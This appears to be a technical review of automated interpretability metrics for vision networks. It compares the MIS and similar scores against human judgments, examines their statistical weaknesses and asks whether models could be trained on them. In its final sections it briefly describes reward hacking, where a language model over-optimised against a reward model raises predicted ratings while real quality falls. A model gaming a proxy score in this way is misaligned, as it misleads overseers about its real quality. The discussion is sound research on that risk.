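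Models differ much more in their worst units than in their best. The 95th percentile of unit scores is about 0.95 in almost every model, while the 5th percentile ranges from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. To see why, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel plotted the distribution of scores for 15 models. Models with low or moderate variation had a single hump. The five models with the most variation had a second, smaller hump just above 0.5, where the program does barely better than chance. The rest of their units scored about as well as those of other models.

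A fairly small share of low-scoring units can move a model far down the ranking. If about a quarter of a model's units average 0.55 and the rest average 0.88, the model's overall average is about 0.80, the bottom of the range.

Colin and colleagues link this tail of uninterpretable units to superposition, but architecture may be another cause. The four models with the most variation are three versions of ResMLP and one GMixer, and the survey's appendix shows one very low-scoring unit from each. Three of the four units come from layers that combine values from different positions in the image. Such a unit may not correspond to any visual feature, and its low score would then reflect the choice of what to count as a unit. Four examples are too few to tell how much of the tail this explains.

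The resolution of a model's input images had no visible influence on its score.

### Layer type, depth and width

Linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, score highest on average. Convolutional layers come next, followed by the normalization layers BatchNorm and LayerNorm, which rescale their inputs. The differences are small but statistically significant. The comparison is partly between networks, because transformers consist mostly of linear layers and LayerNorm, while older networks rely on convolutions and BatchNorm.

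It is also unclear which linear layers the survey covers in vision transformers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel say they followed the 2023 study in using only the layers in the attention heads, but Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who ran that study, say they used the feedforward layers.

The gap between convolutions and BatchNorm probably comes from networks where BatchNorm doesn't directly follow a convolution, or from software that combines BatchNorm with a rectifier. It isn't evidence that normalization makes a unit harder to understand. In a trained network, BatchNorm only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, which keeps the photographs in the same order of activation, or reverses the order if the multiplier is negative. Reversing the order swaps the positive and negative images, which doesn't change the margin. A BatchNorm unit directly after a convolution should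 therefore have practically the same MIS as the convolution's unit.

Scores also change with depth. They start high, fall over the first fifth of a network, rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel summarize this as deeper layers being more interpretable, and they report a similar trend for wider layers. The strength of both trends depends on whether the correlation uses single layers or averages over groups of them:

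| Property | Layer type | Spearman, averages of bins | Spearman, single layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (30 bins) | Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Depth (30 bins) | BatchNorm | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Depth (30 bins) | LayerNorm | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Depth (30 bins) | GroupNorm | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Width (5 bins) | Convolutional and linear | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Width (5 bins) | BatchNorm | 0.50 | 0.10 |

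The main text gives the binned values and the appendix gives the unbinned ones. Binning averages away the differences between layers at the same depth, so the 0.85 measures how steadily the average rises. The 0.43 measures how well depth predicts a single layer's score, and corresponds to about 18% of the variation in rank. The figure for width is about 6%, or 1% for BatchNorm. The binned width correlations are especially weak evidence, because with five points even a Spearman correlation of 0.90 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

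Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel take the width result as a hint that researchers could make models more interpretable by widening layers instead of adding more. Superposition is a possible reason, since a wider layer has more room to give each feature its own unit. But later layers are often wider, and Zimmermann and his colleagues acknowledge that depth could explain the trend. In one direct comparison from the survey, WideResNet-50, which is a ResNet-50 with wider layers, ranks just below the ordinary version for interpretability. Training the same network at several widths would be a better test.

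The human data provide little support for the depth trend. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no substantial correlation between a layer's position and its human score in most of the nine IMI models. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, where later layers scored clearly higher. The three researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may help later layers but harm early ones. With 84 units spread over a whole model, each layer's human average depends on very few units, so the study could easily have missed a moderate trend.

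DreamSim may also exaggerate the trend, because it matches objects better than small details and later layers respond to objects more often. If this raises the MIS of later layers, the gap between the MIS and the human score should grow with depth. Researchers could check this with the existing IMI answers.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons* (2025) measures how clearly the images that strongly activate a neuron split into separate groups, and compares the result with chance. In a widely used convolutional network, neurons in the fourth stage were significantly more polysemantic than those in the third. This appears to conflict with the survey, but both results can be true because a unit that responds to two clear themes can still have a high MIS.

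### Are more accurate models harder to understand?

Across the 835 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have a lower average MIS. The plot gives a Pearson correlation of −0.54 and a Spearman correlation of −0.59, while the text gives −0.5 and −0.55. An earlier preprint has the same mismatch, so the text may never have been updated to match a revised plot. Either way, accuracy accounts for only 25% to 30% of the variance in the average scores.

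The paper also lists the models with the best trade-offs, meaning that no other model beats them on both accuracy and MIS. These are eight of the ten:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | MIS as printed |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.15% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.97% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with GroupNorm | 81.22% | 0.901 |
| ECA-ResNet-101-D, pruned | 82.00% | 0.985 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.72% | 0.890 |
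| ViT-B/8 | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.06% | 0.864 |
| BEiT v2 large | 88.39% | 0.39 |

Two of the values look like misprints. The pruned ECA-ResNet's score of 0.985 is far above the survey's maximum of about 0.91. It would also put that model ahead of GoogLeNet on both measures, so GoogLeNet would not belong on the list. The value has to lie between 0.890 and 0.901, and swapping the 9 and the 8 gives 0.895. The 0.39 for BEiT v2 is below chance and less than half the lowest average in the survey. It may be 0.839 with a missing digit, but only the original data could confirm either correction.

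The remaining rows show that a model can be highly accurate without scoring much lower. The ResNet-50 with GroupNorm is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet and scores 0.007 lower. EVA-02 small is almost 17 points more accurate than GoogLeNet and scores 0.018 lower. Scores seem to drop faster above 86% accuracy, although the difference is still only a few hundredths.

Two studies with human raters found no significant relation between a model's accuracy and its human scores when people saw photographs. The 2023 study tested nine models with accuracies from about 60% to 85%. Scores for photographs showed no dependence on accuracy, but scores for feature visualizations declined as accuracy rose. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers using the clicking and description tasks. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for localizability, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48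 for agreement, none of them significant.

Neither study could reliably detect a relation as strong as the one in the survey:

| Study | Models | Correlation needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel | 9 | about ±0.67 | about 32% |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 | about ±0.81 | about 18% |

These figures are approximate and apply to Pearson correlations at the 5% level. They assume each model's score is exact, so sampling error would have reduced the real chances further. A human study would need about 25 models for an 80% chance of detecting the relation.

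Colin and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that interpretability and task performance are "orthogonal", or unrelated. All three correlations with ImageNet accuracy are negative and about as large as the one in the survey. With six models, a measured correlation of −0.48 is compatible with true values from about −0.93 to 0.54. The correlations with accuracy at segmentation, which means labeling every pixel of an image, are more negative, at −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69. Only the correlations with perceptual grouping, a test of whether a model can tell which parts of an image belong to the same object, are near zero.

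DINOv3 is better evidence for their argument, since it is one of the most capable models in their set and also one of the most understandable of the four foundation models. It shows that a capable model need not score lowest, but not whether capable models tend to score lower.

The survey has enough models to detect the relation, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that its models are not independent. They include more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 that differ mainly in training, and many other closely related models. If accurate models mostly belong to a few recent families that score low for other reasons, accuracy itself may not matter. Comparing models within each family would help separate the two explanations.

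Second, the survey relies entirely on the MIS. The differences between models are small enough that a slight bias in DreamSim against the features of accurate models could produce the whole correlation. Human ratings for 25 models spanning the full range of accuracy would test this. At the IMI rate of 63 workers per model, the ratings would cost about $4,400 before fees and rejected responses.

### One network during training

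Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training photographs, and computed the MIS after each one. Before any training, the network scored well above chance, at roughly 0.75 judging by the plot. After one epoch the score rose to about 0.93, higher than the average for any fully trained model in the survey. It then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving.

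An untrained network can score above chance because its random filters still respond to some properties of images. The photographs that activate its units most and least suggest that many of the units depend heavily on color. If one end of a unit's range contains mostly blue photographs and the other mostly orange ones, DreamSim can easily match the queries. People probably could too, so the high score may accurately predict human choices. Nobody appears to have tested this, although human scores for 84 untrained units would cost only about $176 at the IMI rate.

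A model average of 0.80 in the survey is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but only 0.05 above the 0.75 scored by an untrained network. The best baseline for each model would be an untrained copy of the same architecture, but the survey doesn't include one.

The jump in the first epoch comes mainly from later layers, while early layers hardly improve. In the preprint, the last BatchNorm layer in each block was identified as the main source of the increase, but the published version reports no general difference between BatchNorm and convolutions. A likely reason for the preprint's result is that training recipes for ResNets often set those BatchNorm layers to output zero at the start. Their units would then be constant and score near 0.5 until training began, so the rise from that score would look like a large improvement.

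Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the scores rise and then fall because of the order in which the network learns features. Detectors for colors and simple shapes help most quickly early on, because these features are weakly related to certain classes. For example, a blue image is more likely to show a fish. Later in training, more complex detectors that people find harder to interpret replace the simple ones. As support, they show a few units whose scores dropped sharply. After the first epoch, the photographs that activate these units share an obvious visual feature, but by the end of training it is less clear what they share. Since they picked units with some of the largest drops, the examples don't show how often this happens.

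Another possible explanation is that the score favors simple visual features, because DreamSim matches colors easily but can miss details and abstract rules that people notice. Part of the decline would then come from the proxy, and people's scores would fall less than the MIS. Both explanations may be partly right. Asking people to rate the same units after the first and last epochs would show how much each contributes.

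Human ratings would not settle whether a network full of color detectors deserves a high score. This question also arises in an independent study of pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network to make it smaller. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet by removing single weights, whole filters, or the connections from some input channels. The MIS had almost no correlation (0.092) with the share of weights removed.

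Some of the pruned networks still had high scores although their accuracy had fallen to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that the two results are compatible. A network that mainly distinguishes colors may classify almost at random, yet an observer could still predict which of its units an image will activate. The MIS therefore doesn't measure whether a unit helps with the network's task.

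They also found that the units in GoogLeNet's final layer scored low in every network, which is harder to explain. Each of these units represents one class, so its strongest images should mostly show the same kind of object and be easy to match. In the three pruned networks they examined more closely, a unit's score was also unrelated to how accurately the network recognized its class. The cause could be an error in how they calculated the scores, and the 835-model survey can't be used for comparison because it leaves out the last layer.

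Language models show a similar pattern. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized versions of them. A common automated score for explanations of the SAEs' units was similar in both cases. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test scores for image models, checking whether they differ between trained SAEs and an untrained one, and between trained SAEs and random activations. It doesn't include the MIS, which could be tested the same way.

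The fall in the MIS during training matches the negative correlation across models, but it adds less evidence than the same number of independent data points would, because all the epochs come from a single run with one architecture and one training recipe. After the first epoch, accuracy mostly rises and the score mostly falls, so the two would correlate strongly even if neither influenced the other.

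### Sparse autoencoders

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also used the MIS to test whether SAE units are easier to understand than a layer's original ones. They tried two layers and got different results.

The first was a GoogLeNet layer whose original units already averaged 0.912. Units from standard SAEs and a variant called Gated SAEs, trained with various settings, scored between about 0.90 and 0.92, so there was no clear gain. Gated SAEs preserved more of the network's performance for a given number of active units, but they did not score systematically higher than standard SAEs.

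The second was a ResNet-50 layer with a lower average of 0.854. Here they trained standard SAEs with ten times as many units as the layer and varied how strongly training discouraged units from being active:

| Average number of active units | MIS |
|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 75 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 49 | 0.918 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
| 35 | 0.918 |

All eight SAEs scored higher than the original layer, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the best one. An SAE with about 100 active units already achieves most of the gain, and making it sparser adds little.

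The GoogLeNet layer may have had too little room to improve, but comparing two layers from different networks can't establish that. The ResNet-50 table also doesn't show how well each SAE preserves the layer's information. An SAE could score well by keeping the features that are easy to recognize and losing the others, so a higher MIS is a real improvement only if the reconstruction is good.

No later study appears to have computed the MIS for SAEs, although several have evaluated SAEs on newer image models with other scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how similar a unit's strongly activating images are to each other, giving more weight to those that activate it most. The paper reports that SAE units are more consistent than the original neurons of models such as CLIP. That is more favorable to SAEs than the GoogLeNet result,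 but the models, layers and scores all differ.

The choice of score could matter a lot. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared several measures of SAE quality for image models, including this similarity score and one based on written explanations. Only three pairs of measures were more than moderately correlated. An SAE that does well on one score may therefore do poorly on another, and human raters still need to confirm the gains in MIS on one ResNet-50 layer.

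## What else could stand in for the human rater?

The MIS imitates one task, the choice between two query images. Other automated scores measure how similar a unit's top images are, or have a language model describe the unit and predict its activations. Human studies have tested several of these scores, mostly on a smaller scale than for the MIS.

### How alike the top images are

The interpretability index of Klindt and colleagues was an early score of this type. A later one is the MonoSemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It uses a large set of images instead of a fixed number of top ones. The score is a weighted average of the cosine similarities between all pairs, computed from the embeddings of an image encoder, usually DINOv2. The unit's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, set the weights. If aₙ is the rescaled activation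 for image n and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, then:

MonoSemanticity = sum of (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) / sum of (aₙ × aₘ)

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, but the published scores can't have been computed that way. They go up to 1.00, whereas a unit that is fully active on 1% of the images and inactive on the rest would score about 0.0001, even if the images that activate it were identical.

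To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers showed people the 16 most activating photographs for each of two units. They asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study covered 1,000 pairs of units, with three answers per pair from a pool of 71 workers, and the majority answer counted. People agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases according to the main text, or about 81% according to the detailed results in the appendix. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were:

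| Difference between the two scores | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

(The main text gives 93.5% for the last row.)

The overall agreement figure is higher than it would be for randomly chosen pairs because the researchers deliberately included many pairs with very different scores. In a typical SAE from the study, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the scores followed a bell curve, most randomly chosen pairs would differ by less than 0.2, and people would agree with the score about 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement on close pairs must come from the raters, who may find those pairs hard to tell apart.

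The score is also nearly useless for comparing a network's original neurons. With DINOv2 as the encoder, CLIP's neurons average 0.0135 in every layer tested, and the best and worst both round to 0.01. Most of these neurons are moderately active on almost every image, so the weighted average is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset. Yet in IMI, people scored about 80% on two other CLIP models. A neuron can therefore have recognizable extremes and still get the lowest possible rating.

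*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* avoids this problem with its "clarity" measure, which compares only a unit's top images. The program first crops each photograph to the part relevant to the unit, which should help with the small details that DreamSim can miss. For vision transformers, it has to approximate this part with an enlarged activation map.

In user studies with more than 218 participants, clarity and two related measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments. That figure can't be compared directly with the MIS's 0.80, because the participants judged different units and did a different task. They also had to find the odd one out among three sets of images, and the program often did better. The researchers suspect that some participants hurried. If the program does detect themes that people overlook, it will overrate the units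 that have them.

Vision transformers tend to be harder to understand than ResNets by both clarity and the MIS. The results on training seem to conflict. The MIS of a ResNet-50 fell after the first epoch, while SemanticLens found clearer units in a more extensively trained ResNet-50 than in the older version. One possible reason is that the MIS result was averaged over the whole network, while SemanticLens examined only the layer before the output, where longer training can produce units specific to a single class, such as a unit for one dog breed's fur.

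### What the negative images add

None of these similarity scores uses negative images, so a unit can't score well merely because its weakly activating images are easy to recognize. But they also can't tell whether the theme of the top images is absent from the bottom ones. Three invented units show the difference, using the MIS formula from earlier:

| Unit | Similarity among top images | Similarity among bottom images | Similarity between top and bottom | MIS |
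|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs against unrelated images | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated images against sky | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Dogs against other dogs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.78 |

A score based only on the top images gives the first and third units the same score, 0.6, and the second a much lower one. The MIS ranks the second unit well above the third. If the goal is to name what activates a unit, the low score for the second unit is right. But "dog" would be a poor explanation of the third unit, which must respond to some difference between dogs.

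The negative images also make the MIS less sensitive to the choice of embedding model. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, so switching to CLIP raises units' scores even when the units haven't changed. The MIS subtracts each query's similarity to the opposite set, so a constant added to every similarity cancels out.

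This inflation affects the level of the MonoSemanticity score more than the ranking. In the study with 1,000 pairs, the score agreed with people about 81% of the time whether it used DINOv2 or CLIP. But the average score for the same SAE units can be 0.19 with one encoder and 0.61 with the other, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same encoder.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside encoder. It counts two images as similar if they activate many of the same SAE units. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, it correlated with the MonoSemanticity score at above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. But none of the five parts of their evaluation involves human raters. The score also relies on the SAE under study to measure similarity, so if that SAE doesn't distinguish two kinds of images, the score may treat them as one theme.

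### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it could do the forced-choice task directly. No published study appears to have tried this. IMI includes the images and human answers for 7,670 such trials. A researcher could run the model on every trial twice, swapping the queries' positions the second time, then compare the model's score for each unit with the human score. To improve on the MIS, the model's scores would need a correlation with the human scores above 0.80.

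A strong model might choose correctly so often that its accuracy would not distinguish one unit from another. The probability it assigns to each answer would be more informative, and less extreme queries would also help. The goal is to predict where people fail, so a stand-in gains nothing by doing better than people at the task.

In existing studies, the models instead judge or use written descriptions of units. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the image-text model SigLIP to estimate whether each photograph in ImageNet's validation set fits a description. A description scores well if these estimates correlate with the unit's activations. They then had people judge a sample of the photographs in SigLIP's place. This covered 100 units from each of two networks and five methods of writing descriptions.

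For the vision transformer, SigLIP and people ranked the five methods in the same order. For ResNet-50, they agreed on the best method, but the method SigLIP ranked fourth came second with people, by a margin well within the error. These results support using SigLIP to compare methods. As with the MIS and whole models, though, agreement on averages doesn't show that SigLIP can rank single units.

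*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a vision SAE study from September 2026, uses a language model both to explain a unit and to predict its activations. The program divides each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a vision-language model writes a caption for each patch. A language model then reads the captions from five top images, along with the unit's activation on each patch, and writes an explanation. It predicts the activations for five other top images and five random ones using only that explanation and the new images' captions. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the unit's autointerpretability score.

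Swapping the captions at random reduced the average score in one test from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. But captions leave out visual detail, so a low score may mean only that the captioner didn't mention the right texture. According to the paper, newer models could work from the images directly.

The human check was very small. Sixteen people whose answers passed screening did the same task for two units from an SAE trained on bird photographs, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water. Even this took them 25 minutes on average. The researchers excluded six of the 20 test images, on which the unit was inactive. Across the other 14, the program's score and people's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

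The correlation is across images, so it shows that people and the program tended to do worse on the same images. It can't show that the program ranks units the way people would, because there were only two units. The program also scored higher than the average participant on both units, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

The study found no correlation between its score and the MonoSemanticity score, but this may be due to the formula. Its appendix repeats the version that divides by the number of pairs, which gives a unit a lower score just for being active on fewer images. Consistent with this, the study's MonoSemanticity scores range from 0.0004 to 0.106, far below those in the original paper, and the SAEs with fewer active units score lower in all nine combinations of network and dataset. The study links the low values to training on patches instead of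 whole images. If the code follows the printed formula, the lack of correlation isn't evidence against either score, and dividing by the sum of the weights would allow a fair comparison.

Researchers can also test a description without a rater. *Letting the neural code speak* generates new images from descriptions of a neuron's preferred and non-preferred features, then checks whether a computer model of the neuron responds as predicted. This would be easier with an image model, because the real unit is available. The test shows whether a description is accurate, but not whether a person would have come up with it from the photographs.

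### Shortcuts in automated tests

An automated test can produce high scores for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows this for language models. In one common test, a language model reads an explanation of a unit and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. In stored tests for units of GPT-2, a small language model, passages that did not activate the unit had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for passages that did.

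A rule that only counts the marks, and is told how many the non-activating passages have, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passages, so guessing gives 0.5. On 500 new units, a similar rule without the extra information still reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

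A score of 0.84 on this test is little evidence that an explanation is good, because a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher. The language models weren't necessarily counting marks, though. When the researcher gave both kinds of passages the same pattern of marks, one model's accuracy changed by only 0.001. The paper also doesn't show that published rankings of units or SAEs are wrong.

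The most useful of the paper's four checks for images is to report the best score possible without the explanation. For the MIS, a good version would pair a unit's queries with another unit's explanation images. The average score should be about 0.5 if the two units respond to unrelated things, but the wrong explanation will often work too if many units in a layer prefer cluttered scenes to plain ones.

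Another check deals with passages cut so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, as it did in 91.3% of activating passages in the stored GPT-2 data. Always predicting a peak at the center gave a correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. The nearest equivalent for images is the clicking task of Colin and colleagues, since photographers tend to put the main object in the center. A program that always clicks the center would provide a baseline.

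The paper also advises separating success within a passage from success between passages. The vision SAE study should do the same for its images, because it mixes top images with random ones. Suppose the patches of top images have an average activation of 4 with a standard deviation of 3, while those of random images average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A program that recognizes the top images but gives all 16 patches of an image the same value would reach a correlation of 0.62, above the highest average for any SAE in the study, 0.43. Recognizing the right images counts in an explanation's favor, but it doesn't show that the explanation identifies the right part of the image.

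The remaining check is to give both kinds of passages the same pattern of marks. This matters less for the forced-choice task, because both queries are unedited photographs chosen in the same way from opposite ends of the unit's range. It becomes relevant when researchers add crops, masks or heatmaps that could differ between the right and wrong answers.

### Cheaper human studies

Instead of replacing raters, an evaluation can use fewer of their answers. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that they cut the cost of an evaluation from $108,000 to $720. Their raters judge written descriptions of units, so the method doesn't directly produce a human interpretability score.

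Earlier studies usually showed people only the images that most activated a unit. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), for example, workers saw a unit's top ten images and rated from 1 to 5 whether a description fit most of them. "Bird" could score 5 even if the unit doesn't activate for most birds. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between the described concept's presence and the unit's activation across all 50,000 validation photographs.

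Having three people judge every photograph would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a random sample of 90 will probably contain none. The study therefore uses importance sampling, which favors the photographs that affect the correlation most, such as those that activate the unit strongly and that SigLIP scores as likely to contain the concept. The more a photograph is favored, the less weight it gets, which keeps the estimate from being skewed. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many photographs as random sampling for the same accuracy.

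The way the program combines workers' answers gives a further saving of about five times. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so the program uses each answer as evidence to update SigLIP's estimate by Bayes' rule. If SigLIP gives a 90% chance that a photograph contains a lizard and two workers disagree with each other, their answers cancel out and the estimate stays at 90%. If both say no, it falls to 17%.

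With two workers answering for each of 90 photographs at 0.4 cents per answer, a description costs $0.72, so the study's 1,000 descriptions cost $720. Without the two improvements, the same accuracy would have cost an estimated $108,000.

The drawback of this saving is that SigLIP's estimates become part of the "human" result. On the vision transformer, the winning method scored 0.151 when the program started from the same 1% chance for every photograph, and 0.238 when it started from SigLIP's estimates. That method had also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. It came first either way, so the ranking at the top is sound, but the higher score doesn't reflect human judgment alone.

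The MIS could reduce the cost of forced-choice studies in a similar way. Under the earlier assumptions, it is about as accurate for a single unit as 30 human answers, so combining it with 30 real answers would give roughly the accuracy of 60. However, any bias in the MIS would also affect the combined score, which would be no use for checking the MIS.

Researchers can remove that bias when estimating the average for a whole model. They would compute the MIS for every unit, have people rate a random sample, and calculate how much the human scores differ from the MIS on average in that sample. Adding this average difference to the model's average MIS gives the corrected estimate. Its precision depends on how much the differences vary, which by the earlier figures is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the human scores. People would therefore need to rate only about 40% as many units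 for the same precision, such as 84 instead of about 210.

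## Would training a model to raise the score be valid?

No published work appears to have trained an image model on the MIS. In the closest attempt, from February 2026, researchers trained networks on the MonoSemanticity score instead. That score rose and accuracy held up, but the researchers did not ask people whether the units had become easier to understand. Training on the MIS would be valid only if people also came to understand the units better as the score rose, and the score could rise in several ways without this.

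### The case for trying

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released IMI partly for this purpose. They argued that researchers have to optimize for interpretability explicitly, because larger models and datasets don't produce it on their own, and hoped that IMI would lead to an automated measure that could guide such training. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then built one, the MIS, and describe a differentiable approximation of it as valuable for "explicitly training models to be interpretable".

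Training could also make the network's own units clearer, which a sparse autoencoder can't do because it leaves the network unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to raise the score need not reduce its performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) trained small artificial networks with different learning rates. The networks reached the same loss but had very different numbers of neurons that respond to a single feature. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one such neuron. If many solutions perform equally well, an extra training term could favor the ones that are easier to interpret. But these networks had 1,024 neurons for 512 features, and a real image model may have far more features than neurons.

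### Making the score trainable

A network learns by gradient descent. After each batch of images, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This doesn't work with the MIS. The weights affect a unit's score only by determining which photographs are among its 200 most and 200 least activating. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves those sets unchanged, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. When a photograph enters or leaves a set, the score jumps.

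Finding the sets also means running the whole dataset through the network, which is far too slow to repeat after every update.

A smooth version could give every photograph a weight that grows with its activation. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show that a hard cutoff makes the selected images unstable, because a slight shift in the threshold can replace many of them. They propose exponential weights instead. They use these to generate explanation images, not to train networks, but the same idea could be applied to the MIS. If aₙ is a unit's standardized activation for photograph n, the weights for the positive and negative sides would be:

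w₊ₙ = exp(β × aₙ) / sum of exp(β × aₘ) over all photographs m

w₋ₙ = exp(−β × aₙ) / sum of exp(−β × aₘ) over all photographs m

With β = 1 and four photographs whose activations are 3, 2, 0 and −1, the positive weights are 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. A small change in an activation now changes the weights slightly instead of swapping one photograph for another.

The rest follows the original formula. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the weighted averages of the photographs' DreamSim embeddings. The average similarity between two different photographs on the positive side is

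s₊₊ = (‖μ₊‖² − sum of w₊ₙ²) / (1 − sum of w₊ₙ²)

The subtraction removes each photograph's similarity to itself. The negative side has a matching s₋₋, and the similarity between the two sides is s₊₋ = μ₊ · μ₋. The smooth score is then

σ(6.25 × (s₊₊ + s₋₋ − 2 × s₊₋))

DreamSim doesn't have to run during training, because the program can reuse the stored embeddings. Only the activations depend on the network's weights.

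With a large β, this version stays close to the MIS, but only a handful of photographs affect the gradient. Lowering β brings in more photographs but makes the score measure something broader. A batch of 2,048 photographs also has only about a one in four chance of containing any of a unit's top 200, so the program would have to store likely candidates and add them to batches. The formula applies the sigmoid once, to the average margin, which would overrate units that do well in some tasks and fail in others. Researchers should therefore check on IMI that the smooth version still predicts human scores before they train with it.

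### Why the correlation may not survive training

In their impact statement, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn that automation may lead researchers to optimize for metrics that never fully match human judgment. This could produce models that "ace our metric" but whose decision-making people still can't follow. They add that this could be a safety risk if someone assumed a model with a high MIS was transparent and trusted it more.

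The correlation of 0.80 between the MIS and human scores was measured in networks that were not trained to raise the MIS. In these networks, the two scores rise together because a recognizable theme helps both DreamSim and people. Training a model to raise the MIS can break this link if there is an easier way to raise it than making themes recognizable.

Suppose the MIS is the sum of two independent parts, one that matches people's understanding and one that comes from quirks of the program. If the first part accounts for 64% of the variance among ordinary units, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with people's understanding. Now suppose that changing either part reduces accuracy, that the loss grows with the square of the change, and that changing the second part loses a quarter as much accuracy as an equal change to the first. Raising the MIS by 0.10 with the least loss of accuracy then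 means raising the second part by 0.08 and the first by only 0.02. The correlation cannot predict this split, because it doesn't measure how much accuracy each change loses.

Choosing among existing networks is safer than training one to raise the score. If the MIS and human scores have the same spread, a unit whose MIS is 0.10 higher than another's should score about 0.08 higher with people, because nothing has altered the relation between the two scores. The SAE experiment on a ResNet-50 layer was this kind of selection, because it used the MIS only to compare finished SAEs. Picking the best of eight similar candidates typically yields a score about 1.4 standard deviations above their average. By contrast, a training run of 90 epochs on ImageNet, with 1,024 photographs per batch, makes about 113,000 updates, each of which can adjust millions of weights toward a higher score.

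Several studies fall between measuring and training:

- *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* trained networks with different amounts of dropout, sparsity pressure and data augmentation, and for different numbers of epochs, to see how these settings affect its interpretability scores.
- *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two sparsity penalties to the training of SAEs and uses the MonoSemanticity score as its main measure of the outcome.
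- *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) goes further by using a score to steer training. Its SAEs put more weight on reconstructing dimensions with high "semantic consistency", a measure of whether a dimension keeps to one meaning. Semantic consistency then rose in the SAEs' own units, but a measure that helped shape the training is weak evidence of its success.

Repeated selection can also become a slow form of training. A team that adjusts its settings hundreds of times to raise the MIS will eventually favor settings that suit the program's quirks.

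Learned stand-ins for human judgment can fail badly when optimized directly. For example, training a language model too hard against a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, can keep raising the predicted rating while the real one falls. DreamSim has a similar weakness, since an optimizer can make its output wrong by altering images slightly. Training on the MIS with natural exemplars would constrain the optimizer more, because it could change only which photographs activate a unit, not the photographs themselves.

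### What happened with a similar score

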